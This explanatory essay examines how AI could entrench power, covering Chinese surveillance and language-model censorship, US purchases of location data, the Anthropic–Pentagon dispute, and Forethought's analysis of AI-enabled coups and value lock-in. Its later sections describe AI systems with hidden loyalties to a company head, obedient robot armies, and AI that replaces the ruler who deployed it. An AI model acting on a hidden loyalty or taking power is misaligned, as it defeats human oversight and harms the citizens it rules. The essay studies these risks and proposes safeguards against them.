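By November 2022 China's government had spent almost three years trying to eliminate Covid by confining whole districts to their homes. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people, and many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Mourners gathered in Shanghai two days later. By the end of that weekend people were protesting in Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu, Guangzhou and other cities, and on dozens of university campuses. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper. In Shanghai some called for the Communist Party and its leader, Xi Jinping, to step down.

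China by then had the most elaborate surveillance system in the world, but it did not prevent the protests. They had few planners for the police to arrest beforehand. Lockdown had given people in every city the same grievance, the fire gave them the same occasion to protest, and they shared videos faster than censors could delete them. Software that searched for forbidden words was also of little use against protesters holding blank sheets of paper.

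Surveillance worked better after the protests began. Police filled the streets where people had gathered, stopped passers-by and searched their phones for foreign apps. Some protesters who had covered their faces received calls from the police within a day or two, apparently because their phones had placed them at the scene. The street protests were largely over within a week. In the following weeks, police quietly detained some participants and held several for months.

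On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protests probably hastened this, but officials had already begun to loosen the rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading faster than they could contain it, and local governments were running out of money for testing. Xi began a third term as president the following March.

So the protesters may have helped to change a policy that affected 1.4 billion people, but they did not weaken the party's hold on power. This is consistent with *AI-tocracy*, which found that AI reduced, but did not eliminate, the effect of weather that made unrest slightly more likely in one place at a time. Nobody has measured how AI affects unrest after a shock that hits the whole country at once, which is the kind that brings governments down.

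### Language models as censors and police analysts

Since 2022 China's censors have gained large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which would have helped them then. These models can judge what a post means, while a keyword filter misses irony, allusion and new slang. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 items assembled for a language model to sort. It included instructions for the model to flag sensitive material about politics, the military and social life, including pollution scandals, labour disputes and political satire. One item used an old saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, a comment on how quickly powerful people lose their followers, and contained no word that a filter would block. The newest entries dated from December 2024. It is unknown who built the database or how well the model performed.

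Police agencies also want such models for analysis. In October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of the movements of Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people whom China has detained in large numbers in Xinjiang. The request is evidence of what an official wanted, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built the system. In February 2026 the company described another user, with ties to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to silence critics abroad. According to those reports, the campaign used hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts.

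These examples show that officials are trying out language models, but they show very little about the results. No study comparable to *AI-tocracy* has yet measured whether language models reduce protest, and the campaign against critics abroad still needed a large staff. But reading was the most labour-intensive part of the Stasi's work. The Stasi collected far more paper than its officers could use, and language models remove that limit almost completely.

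### What American agencies can buy

The United States has also collected more information about its people than officials could read, and much of it is for sale. Many phone apps record their users' locations and pass them to advertisers. Data brokers buy the records, combine them and sell them to anyone who pays, including the government. The records usually carry a number instead of a name, but a phone that is at one address every night and another every working day is easy to match to its owner.

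In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies have taken the view that the ruling applies to data they demand, not data they buy. A report for the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, acknowledged that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones now have much the same effect. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the National Security Agency admitted to buying records of Americans' internet traffic without a warrant.

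Attempts to stop the purchases have had mixed results. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had broken privacy rules when they used bought location data. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that one of the three, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had since bought access to a tool that draws on data from hundreds of millions of phones. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

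Until recently, an analyst needed hours or days to reconstruct one person's life from these records, so agencies had to choose whom to examine. AI could do this for everyone. An official could ask for a list of all the people who attended a particular protest and then visited a journalist's home. The law treats an analyst's search and an AI's search of everyone alike, because it restricts how the government obtains data much more than how it uses them.

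### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 this gap in the law became the subject of a public dispute. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million but refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It argued that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses a tool it has bought.

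Limiting the use of AI to "any lawful purpose" protects people only as much as the law does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in February that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Military contractors were told to cut ties with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance, and it tightened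 the wording a few days later after criticism.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different decisions. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noted that days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology, which made little sense if he feared sabotage.

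On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that under this law it was enough that the model might be unreliable, even if the supplier had no bad intentions. The judges cited one agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malice.

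On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons for it later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Federal contractors that use Claude remain exposed until Anthropic wins, because the government needed to win only one of the two cases, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*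 (2026).

The appeals court's ruling lets the government exclude a supplier because the company or its model might refuse a request. A commander has good reason to want software that works in battle, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. But the ruling also matters for surveillance, because in every surveillance state so far, the people who did the watching could refuse orders, and regimes have fallen when they did. As AI takes over that work, the nearest equivalent is a model, or the company behind it, that will not carry out a request.

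Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans in bulk. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomed the California decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that had supported Anthropic in court, but complained that Congress had left Americans' privacy to depend on what private companies are willing to do. OpenAI's agreement shows that one company can do little by refusing, because if its competitors accept the work, the government loses only a few months and some quality.

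### Which recovery routes grow narrower

In China, AI mainly hinders revolt from within at an early stage, by making it harder for a small group to become a large one. It does less against crowds that form without organisers, and the evidence doesn't suggest that Chinese soldiers or police have become unnecessary once a crowd is in the street. AI may also make coups harder. Frantz and colleagues describe how the party often leaves complaints about local corruption online so that it can monitor its own officials, and the same methods could expose a plot among them.

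AI also threatens social change, though more slowly. If censors can use language models to remove every allusion to a banned subject as well as every banned word, people may never find out how many others share their opinions. AI has little effect on the other two ways a regime might end, foreign invasion and the death of its leader. Invasion of a large nuclear power was already very unlikely before facial recognition. Xi is 73, and surveillance can't prevent his death, although the Chinese regime has already outlived Mao and Deng.

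The United States has ways of correcting its government that China lacks. The most important is voting out a president, which surveillance does not prevent because voters need secrecy only in the voting booth. But surveillance could help an incumbent harass opponents, find reporters' sources and frighten off donors, and so win an election the incumbent should have lost. This has not happened on the scale that AI would allow, and the agencies' data purchases do not prove that anyone intends it.

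Americans have reversed political surveillance before. From 1956 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to spy on and disrupt civil rights groups, opponents of the Vietnam War and others it considered subversive. The FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide. In March 1971 eight people broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole its files and mailed copies to newspapers. The Washington Post published them, the FBI closed the programme within weeks, and a Senate investigation led to new legal limits on surveillance in 1978.

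About 200 agents searched for the burglars and never identified them. Today the eight burglars would have to leave their phones at home, avoid every camera and licence-plate reader on the way to the office, and hope nobody had noticed their meetings in the weeks beforehand. Edward Snowden showed in 2013 that one person with access to secret files can still expose a surveillance programme, but he gave his name and left the country to do it.

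## A small group that takes power with AI and keeps it

A secret surveillance programme needs staff, and any one of them may leak it, as Edward Snowden did. Taking over a government has needed many more people, all of whom could refuse. AI might remove the need for those people, and might then also remove the ways a usurper could lose power.

### Why coups have needed so many people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The plotters did not need most of the army on their side. Davidson explains why in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, using a theory by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters must therefore convince the rest of the army that the coup has already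 succeeded, which is why they seize the radio station. A tenth of the army may be enough if nobody contradicts them.

The other nine-tenths still matter, because a small group can take and keep power only if they stand aside. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually gave way to a more democratic government because the country could not function while so much of society was unwilling to work with them.

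On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the members out. They did not, and 190 members reached the chamber and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. This was an attempted executive coup, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on his own power. Such coups usually take years. Venezuela, for example, had been a democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers called it authoritarian. Its presidents also needed judges, officials and generals to go along with each step.

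### How AI could replace them

In a report for Forethought, Davidson and his colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and robots that can do a soldier's job. If such AI needs no more computation than a human brain, they think companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. They name three risk factors: AI staff loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

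An American president might not have to break the law to get an army that obeys only him. Soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution, but military machines have so far done what their operators told them, and the president is commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks that robots programmed to obey the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he is not confident that its text forbids them. The problem could also arise without anyone planning it, if an army in a hurry bought machines trained to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.

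An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the ministry or army that used it while secretly serving somebody else, most likely the head of the company that made it. Davidson and his colleagues say that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to give a prominent model such a loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect this to become easier as AI takes over the work of the people who might notice. Outside inspectors may also miss a hidden loyalty if their own AI is much weaker than the company's.

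Exclusive access to the best AI would be dangerous even if the army still consisted of people. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. A company that had replaced its researchers with AI might also have only a handful of people who knew what its best system could do. Those people could use it to plan a conventional coup or to build their own weapons.

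Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its products to take over the country that bought them. A fighter plane needs a pilot trained by the air force, and a large army buys from several companies. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for pilots, and if one company's AI designed them all, the army would in effect have a single supplier.

A ruler who took power this way could later replace even his closest allies with machines, which should worry anyone he asks to join him. A general who helps a leader acquire an obedient robot army is making himself unnecessary. If enough generals see this in time, the plot may fail for the usual reason, that too few people will join it.

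### The proposed safeguards

Human institutions disperse power partly as a side effect of needing so many people. Forethought's report proposes safeguards designed to disperse it. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or give a model a hidden loyalty. No one person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, and large operations would need several officials' approval. Armies would buy AI from several independent developers. Auditors would inspect models and the data used to train them, and a company's security would have to work even against its own chief executive. Legislators from all the main parties would know what the best systems could do. The report also suggests, more tentatively, that a government should never use autonomous weapons against its own citizens.

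Davidson points out that a plotter could still seize power if military AI were designed to do nothing when it cannot tell who is lawfully in charge. If a tenth of the machines were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing, the plotter would win, just as plotters do when human soldiers stand aside.

A powerful leader might also abolish the safeguards before seizing power. Davidson and his colleagues reply that no single party can abolish them all. A government, for example, cannot rewrite the terms on which a company sells it AI. They add that many people would seize power only if it were easy, and that nobody knows today who will have the opportunity, so even the powerful have reason to support limits. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon casts doubt on the first argument, because the Pentagon shut the company out and turned to a competitor.

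*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, collects further objections. Warnings about coups may give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble to seize power first. Stricter government control of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but a coup by officials easier. Concentrated power could also reduce other dangers, since a sole developer would have no competitors to race and fewer people would have access to dangerous tools. William MacAskill proposed a middle course in an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, arguing that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor.

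Power may also stay dispersed without special measures. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI may improve slowly enough for competitors to keep up, and that voters, courts and the press will resist once they see what is happening. A coup against one institution leaves the others in place.

Davidson nevertheless told AXRP that he would rank AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, behind AI systems seizing power and ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He puts coups above bioterrorism because many people want power, including some who already control the most advanced AI, while very few want everyone dead and all the powerful have an interest in stopping them. He admits that he has not thought about the comparison in depth, and the ranking depends heavily on his belief that a usurper could hold power for a very long time.

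### Storing a goal without loss

*AGI and Lock-in* argues for that belief. An institution that wanted to pursue one goal indefinitely would have to preserve the goal, find agents that would keep pursuing it, and stop everyone else from interfering.

Past rulers could leave only written instructions, which their successors interpreted as they liked. A ruler with artificial general intelligence could leave behind an AI that had discussed his wishes with him at length, or perhaps a digital copy of his own brain, which could answer questions he had never considered.

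Computer files also decay, but copying solves this. Suppose that each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in any year, that the copies fail independently, and that once a year a machine compares them and restores all of them to the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two fail in the same year. The chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

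| Copies | Yearly chance that the majority is wrong | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 years |
| 9 | 0.0000012% | 82 million years |
| 15 | 0.00000000006% | 1.7 trillion years |

Fifteen copies cost five times as much as three and last about 500 million times as long. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and the next step uses the most common answer.

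All this depends on the copies failing independently. If something corrupts every copy in the same way once in a thousand years on average, no number of copies will preserve the file for much longer than that. Keeping copies on different continents protects against fires and earthquakes, but not against a flaw in whatever is being copied.

### Keeping the enforcers loyal

An AI that governs has to learn about the world, and learning may change its values. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experience can shift them. If AI is similar, its values may drift even though its files are perfectly preserved. A majority vote among identical copies of the AI corrects random drift in individual copies. But if all the copies are given the same persuasive argument, they may all accept it, and the vote won't correct the change.

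Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose checking the AI enforcers against the original saved mind. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of that mind, which have had no time to drift, and give each the relevant facts in a different order. If the copies disagreed, the order had probably affected their answers. For routine work, the institution would often return its systems to an earlier, tested state. In jobs that need long experience, less experienced copies would watch the experienced one and stop it from doing anything disastrous.

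A mind saved centuries ago must learn a great deal before it can judge a new question, and that learning changes it somewhat. It may then be impossible to tell whether it has drifted from its original goal or sensibly applied that goal to new facts. An institution worried about drift could avoid such questions by stopping its systems from considering certain arguments, banning some kinds of philosophy or, in the extreme, halting all technical and social change.

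The plan also assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals they choose. Lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The AI need not be smarter than humans, and its goals need only be close to the ruler's. It can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban any faster, cheaper competitor.

The essay's authors trust this step least, and call the other two solid. They know of no convincing objection to total stability. They cannot rule out every source of drift, but on balance they think an institution could probably eliminate it in practice. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could simply stagnate. They think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years if alien civilisations do not interfere, and they regard a probability of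 at least 20 per cent as fairly robust. These estimates concern whether such a society is feasible, not whether anyone will create one.

A tyranny does not have to last anything like a trillion years for its victims to regard it as permanent. If undetected drift had a one in 100,000 chance of ending the regime each year, the regime would last 100,000 years on average. That is far too short for the essay's grander claims, but it is about twenty times as long as people have been writing.

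### Holding down everyone else

The last step assumes a "dominant institution" that has military and economic power nobody can challenge, has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, and is determined to keep control. It could store everything it needed to rebuild itself in many places, so only a worldwide disaster could destroy it. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption threatens humanity mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops fail, but machines with nuclear power or stored energy could keep running until the dust cleared.

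People could still attack the institution, so it might assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022, eight of the best AI chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they probably did at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, or seven times the world's annual output at the time. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, watching everyone would cost $7 trillion a year. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that computing has become between six and 300 times cheaper per decade. At those rates, a hundredfold drop in price would take between eight and 26 years.

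Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less control would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. Their main doubt is about hacking, because a world run from one centre may have a weak point that a divided world lacks.

An institution like this would close all four recovery routes at once. But the argument assumes dominance and leaves out how anyone would gain it. A coup, even in a large country, leaves the usurper with foreign rivals. Davidson and his colleagues make the separate and more speculative suggestion that the country with the best AI might come to dominate all the others, so whoever seized that country would in effect control the world.

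### A constitution enforced by AI

The same machinery could enforce a set of rules instead of one man's wishes. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could do this with a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and would require every military and police machine to obey the constitution and consult that AI when the meaning was unclear. It would keep copies of the AI in several places and periodically restart the original to check that the enforcers had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court interprets the US Constitution.

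A single country could do the same within its borders. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could inspect the other's military AI well enough to know what it would do. Such a treaty might prevent wars, but it might also allow two dictators to guarantee each other's rule.

An AI-enforced constitution could protect people or trap them, depending on whether it can be changed and who can change it. Madison's constitution also required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and Americans got rid of that clause only after a civil war. An enforcer perfectly loyal to the constitution's original meaning would have kept sending them back. But the constitution also had an amendment procedure, which an AI could enforce too, along with fair elections. MacAskill himself warned in the Wiblin interview that fixing today's best guesses permanently could preserve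 mistakes nobody can see yet.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A group would not need all this technology when it took power. MacAskill describes a world government that will very probably last ten years and uses those years to secure another twenty, and then forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket fast enough never to fall back to Earth.

Dictators already reduce their risk of losing power somewhat by getting rid of their enemies, but in Sandberg's model that risk eventually starts to rise as they age. AI might let it keep falling.

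The average autocracy since 1946, with a 4.8 per cent yearly chance of ending, has a 61 per cent chance of surviving its next ten years. If MacAskill's "very probably" means 90 per cent, the regime's yearly chance of ending must be about 1 per cent in the first ten years, 0.5 per cent in the next twenty, and so on, halving as the terms double in length. The regime would then have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and a 17 per cent chance of surviving seventeen terms, or 1.3 million years.

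A regime that halves its yearly risk of falling every time its term doubles will still fall eventually, though there is a one-in-six chance that this takes more than a million years. To have a chance of never falling, it must also reduce the risk over each term. If that risk is 10 per cent in the first term, 5 per cent in the second, and keeps halving, the regime has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

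This no longer holds if the regime faces even a small danger that it cannot reduce. If rival states or drifting AI have a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing it down each year, whatever it does, it will last at most a thousand years on average. The timing of the risk is also a reason to resist early. In the halving example, the regime faces about half of its total risk in its first ten years.

### Rival states

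Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, believes lock-in is possible but considers it an underdeveloped part of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) that past emperors could not keep things as they were forever because they died, new generations replaced old ones, they could not see or control most of what their subjects did, and droughts and other natural events upset their plans. He thinks technology could remove all these obstacles, but he is much less sure that it could remove competition between societies, because a government in complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad.

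He gives three reasons why such competition might end. The first society to automate research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in a few months. The great powers might divide the available territory, including in space, and agree not to encroach on one another. Or space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* starts from a different point but reaches a similar list. It argues that only a world government, strong coordination between many states, or a strong advantage for defenders could stop competition from shaping the future.

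Rivals weaken the argument mainly by removing a regime's last resort against drift, which is to ban philosophy and new technology whenever they threaten its AI's loyalty. Only a regime that rules the world can do this for long without falling behind competitors. This is a version of Caplan's dilemma, with AI in place of the dictator's successors.

But a country does not have to keep up in everything. North Korea is far poorer than its neighbours, but its weapons deter invasion. If AI made defence much easier than attack, many regimes could be safe in the same way. MacAskill notes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, did not last, because somebody invented a way round them. Predicting whether a tyranny in one country could be permanent therefore depends partly on guessing about weapons that nobody has invented yet.

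Competition might not produce freedom either. Karnofsky describes a future in which rival societies of digital beings have to become ever more productive and aggressive to survive. Beings that do little else eventually fill most of the galaxy. Those living in such a world could not easily change it, even though nobody would have chosen it.

### Do institutions that never die keep their values?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the lock-in argument, from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality does not bring dominance, since one can easily imagine competing immortals. He also argues that it does not bring stable values, since companies, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely and still change their values a great deal. Computer programs do not age, but people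 keep changing them, and they gradually stop working.

*AGI and Lock-in*, which appeared a year later, answers part of this. A company's values change largely because new people run it and competitors force it to adapt. A dominant institution staffed by copies of one AI would have neither new people nor competitors. Programs usually stop working because the machines and other programs around them change, and an institution that controlled everything could prevent that. But this answer applies only to an institution that already dominates the world. Hanson doubts that anyone could get that far, because one AI project would have to leap suddenly ahead of everyone else.

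He adds that "forever" is the wrong word, because any power based on Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. The essay agrees about aliens, but they would come too late to help anyone living before then.

MacAskill's book recommends that humanity limit competition between value systems and take time to reflect before making any irreversible choice. Hanson's more troubling warning is that an authority strong enough to enforce this would also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. The same worry applies to a coalition of democracies that builds superintelligence, because its members would have to ensure that nobody could capture it.

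### AI that disobeys and rulers who change their minds

One reason power might stay dispersed, according to 80,000 Hours, is that a sensible plotter will not risk his life relying on AI if nobody can make it reliably obedient. But Davidson pointed out in the AXRP interview that the plotter only has to *believe* the AI is loyal. If he is wrong, his coup may still succeed, and the AI may later replace him, in which case the population would have lost control of its future to the AI.

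Unsolved alignment is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a small group of people could keep power with AI than to doubt that they could seize it. A coup requires AI that obeys until the ruler is secure, while lock-in requires AI that obeys, or at least faithfully follows the original goal, for as long as the regime is to last.

A secure ruler might have second thoughts. MacAskill accepts this but thinks it is less likely than it sounds, because moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views, and nobody could force a dictator to do that. People who seize power are also more likely than others to be cruel, vain and manipulative.

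Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also raise the possibility that almost nobody would set up an institution with a goal they could never change themselves. That would make permanently fixed values rare, but it would do little for a dictator's subjects. A dictator who stays alive and remains free to change his mind can still make his rule secure against everyone else. His policies may change from one decade to the next, but his subjects have no more chance of removing him than if his policies stayed the same. For them, the harm is irreversible even though nobody has locked in a particular set of values.

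### Feasible and likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly confident about whether permanent rule could be achieved. It offers little on whether this will happen, but gives one general reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. A yearly chance of one in a thousand, for example, gives a 63 per cent chance within a thousand years. Karnofsky likewise argues that a society that rejects lock-in must keep rejecting it, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could establish it indefinitely.

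That reasoning supports lock-in of some kind, but a permanent ban on dictatorship would also be lock-in, so it does not show that a society will reach stable tyranny first. The yearly chance is also unlikely to stay fixed, because people who survive one attempted coup usually make the next one harder.

MacAskill relies more on motive. Rulers have tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs throughout history, and he sees no reason they would stop once it becomes easier. Longer lives would strengthen the temptation, since a ruler who expected to live for centuries would enjoy the benefits himself. This is good evidence that somebody will try. Whether they succeed depends on how far ahead of everyone else they are at the time, and we can learn very little about that from the history of rulers.

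### What AI could do in 2026

Davidson and his colleagues wrote in April 2025 that a coup of this kind would need AI far beyond what then existed. By the autumn of 2026 the gap had narrowed in some respects. AI models were writing much of the code at the companies that make them, and could find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software with little human help. Davidson was already surprised in 2025 by experiments in which AI changed people's minds about as well as the most persuasive humans. He expected AI to take longer to become good at political strategy, because a plan for winning over a parliament can't be tested as quickly as code.

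The gap is much wider for work done outside computers. No army has machines that could replace its soldiers, and no government could dismiss its officials and continue to function. AI models also aren't reliably loyal. Developers still find that their most capable models sometimes go beyond their instructions, which is a problem for anyone hoping to rule through them for ten years, let alone permanently.

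MacAskill thinks a group may already be able to reach lock-in escape velocity, because it could hold power for a few years by ordinary means and use that time to develop the technology it still lacks for lock-in. But during those years it would have to rely on human guards and officials, as Yoon did in Seoul.

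## Loss of citizens' leverage: oil states as a precedent for AI

A president who still needs human guards and officials also needs the people who feed, pay and train them. This is partly why most governments listen to their citizens. Citizens' leverage is what they can withhold from rulers: work, taxes, military service, obedience and votes. If machines did the work, generated the revenue and policed the streets, a government could stop listening without anyone staging a coup, and its citizens might have nothing left to bargain with.

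### Why rulers share power

Many democracies began when a ruling elite extended the vote, even though it could expect to pay higher taxes as a result. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, argues that elites did this to avoid revolution. Citizens outnumber the elite but can seldom act together. When a war or a slump gives them the chance, the elite can buy them off, use force or share power. The elite usually loses least by buying them off, but citizens know that it can stop paying once they disperse. The vote is harder to take back, so it gives them more assurance of future benefits. J. R. Stephens, who spoke for the Chartists, a British working-class movement of the 1830s and 1840s, described universal suffrage as a working man's right to a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner.

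The theory depends on two comparisons. Let δ be the elite's share of the population and θ its share of income. A revolution takes everything from the elite but destroys a fraction μ of the country's income. Citizens gain only if θ > μ, that is, if the elite's share of income is larger than the share the fighting would destroy.

The elite then compares force with democracy. Force costs it a fraction κ of its income, through strikes, damage and foreign sanctions. Democracy costs it whatever tax the majority votes for. If the tax rate is τ, everyone shares the proceeds equally and the tax itself causes no waste, the elite does better to share power when

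κ > τ(θ − δ)/θ

Suppose that a tenth of the population receives half of all income. If the average income is 100, each member of this elite has 500 and everyone else has about 56. A revolution that destroyed 45 per cent of income would leave each citizen with 61, so the citizens' threat to revolt is credible. If they instead get the vote and set a tax of 25 per cent, with the revenue shared equally, each citizen has 67 and each member of the elite has 400. Democracy therefore costs the elite 20 per cent of its income, so it will grant the vote if using force would cost it 30 per cent. Promising the same tax without granting the vote would prevent a revolution only if the citizens thought the elite at least 50 per cent likely to keep its word.

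AI could change both sides of the inequality. Force costs the elite less if factories keep running during a strike and no soldier can refuse to shoot. Democracy costs them more if wages dwindle and nearly all income goes to machine owners, because voters will then want a higher tax. The invented figures below illustrate how far the balance could shift.

| | People do the work | AI does the work |
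|---|---|---|
| Elite's share of income (θ) | 50% | 90% |
| Tax rate that voters choose (τ) | 25% | 50% |
| Cost of democracy to the elite | 20% of its income | 44% of its income |
| Cost of force to the elite (κ) | 30% of its income | 5% of its income |
| Cheaper choice for the elite | Share power | Use force |

Some countries have resembled the right-hand column without AI. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that dictatorships in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Paraguay lasted for most of the twentieth century partly because extreme inequality gave the rich so much to lose from democracy. They explain coups against existing democracies in a similar way, so how much the rich stand to lose also matters to people who already have the vote.

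But poverty also makes people more willing to take risks. In the simplest version of the model, a revolution always succeeds. If it can fail, and failed rebels lose everything, the citizens in the left-hand column would need a 91 per cent chance of winning before they revolted, while those in the right-hand column would need only 18 per cent. The owners of the machines would therefore need either a nearly unbeatable defence or to pay people enough that they don't revolt.

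Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, partly for this theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) cites strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary economic slumps and are more likely after mass mobilisation. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, which all introduced reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. The article quotes a sceptical reply that most countries which reformed had also seen large demonstrations that achieved nothing obvious.

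### What oil did to democracy

No government yet relies on AI for most of its revenue, but oil, which a small workforce can produce, already plays that role in several countries. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because they live off the rent from a natural resource. Kuwait's government, for example, gets around nine-tenths of its revenue from oil and charges its people no income tax. The American federal government, by contrast, raised about 84 per cent of its revenue in 2024 from individual income and payroll taxes.

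Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and religion, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not, which fits the theory, since farming needs many more people. Ross found tentative support for three explanations: oil governments taxed little and spent freely, so people made fewer demands; they could afford larger security forces; and fewer of their citizens moved into the industrial and service jobs in which people elsewhere had learned to organise.

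Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was an absolute monarchy before oil was found there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using records that in some cases go back to the nineteenth century. Countries did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals, and in some tests they became more democratic.

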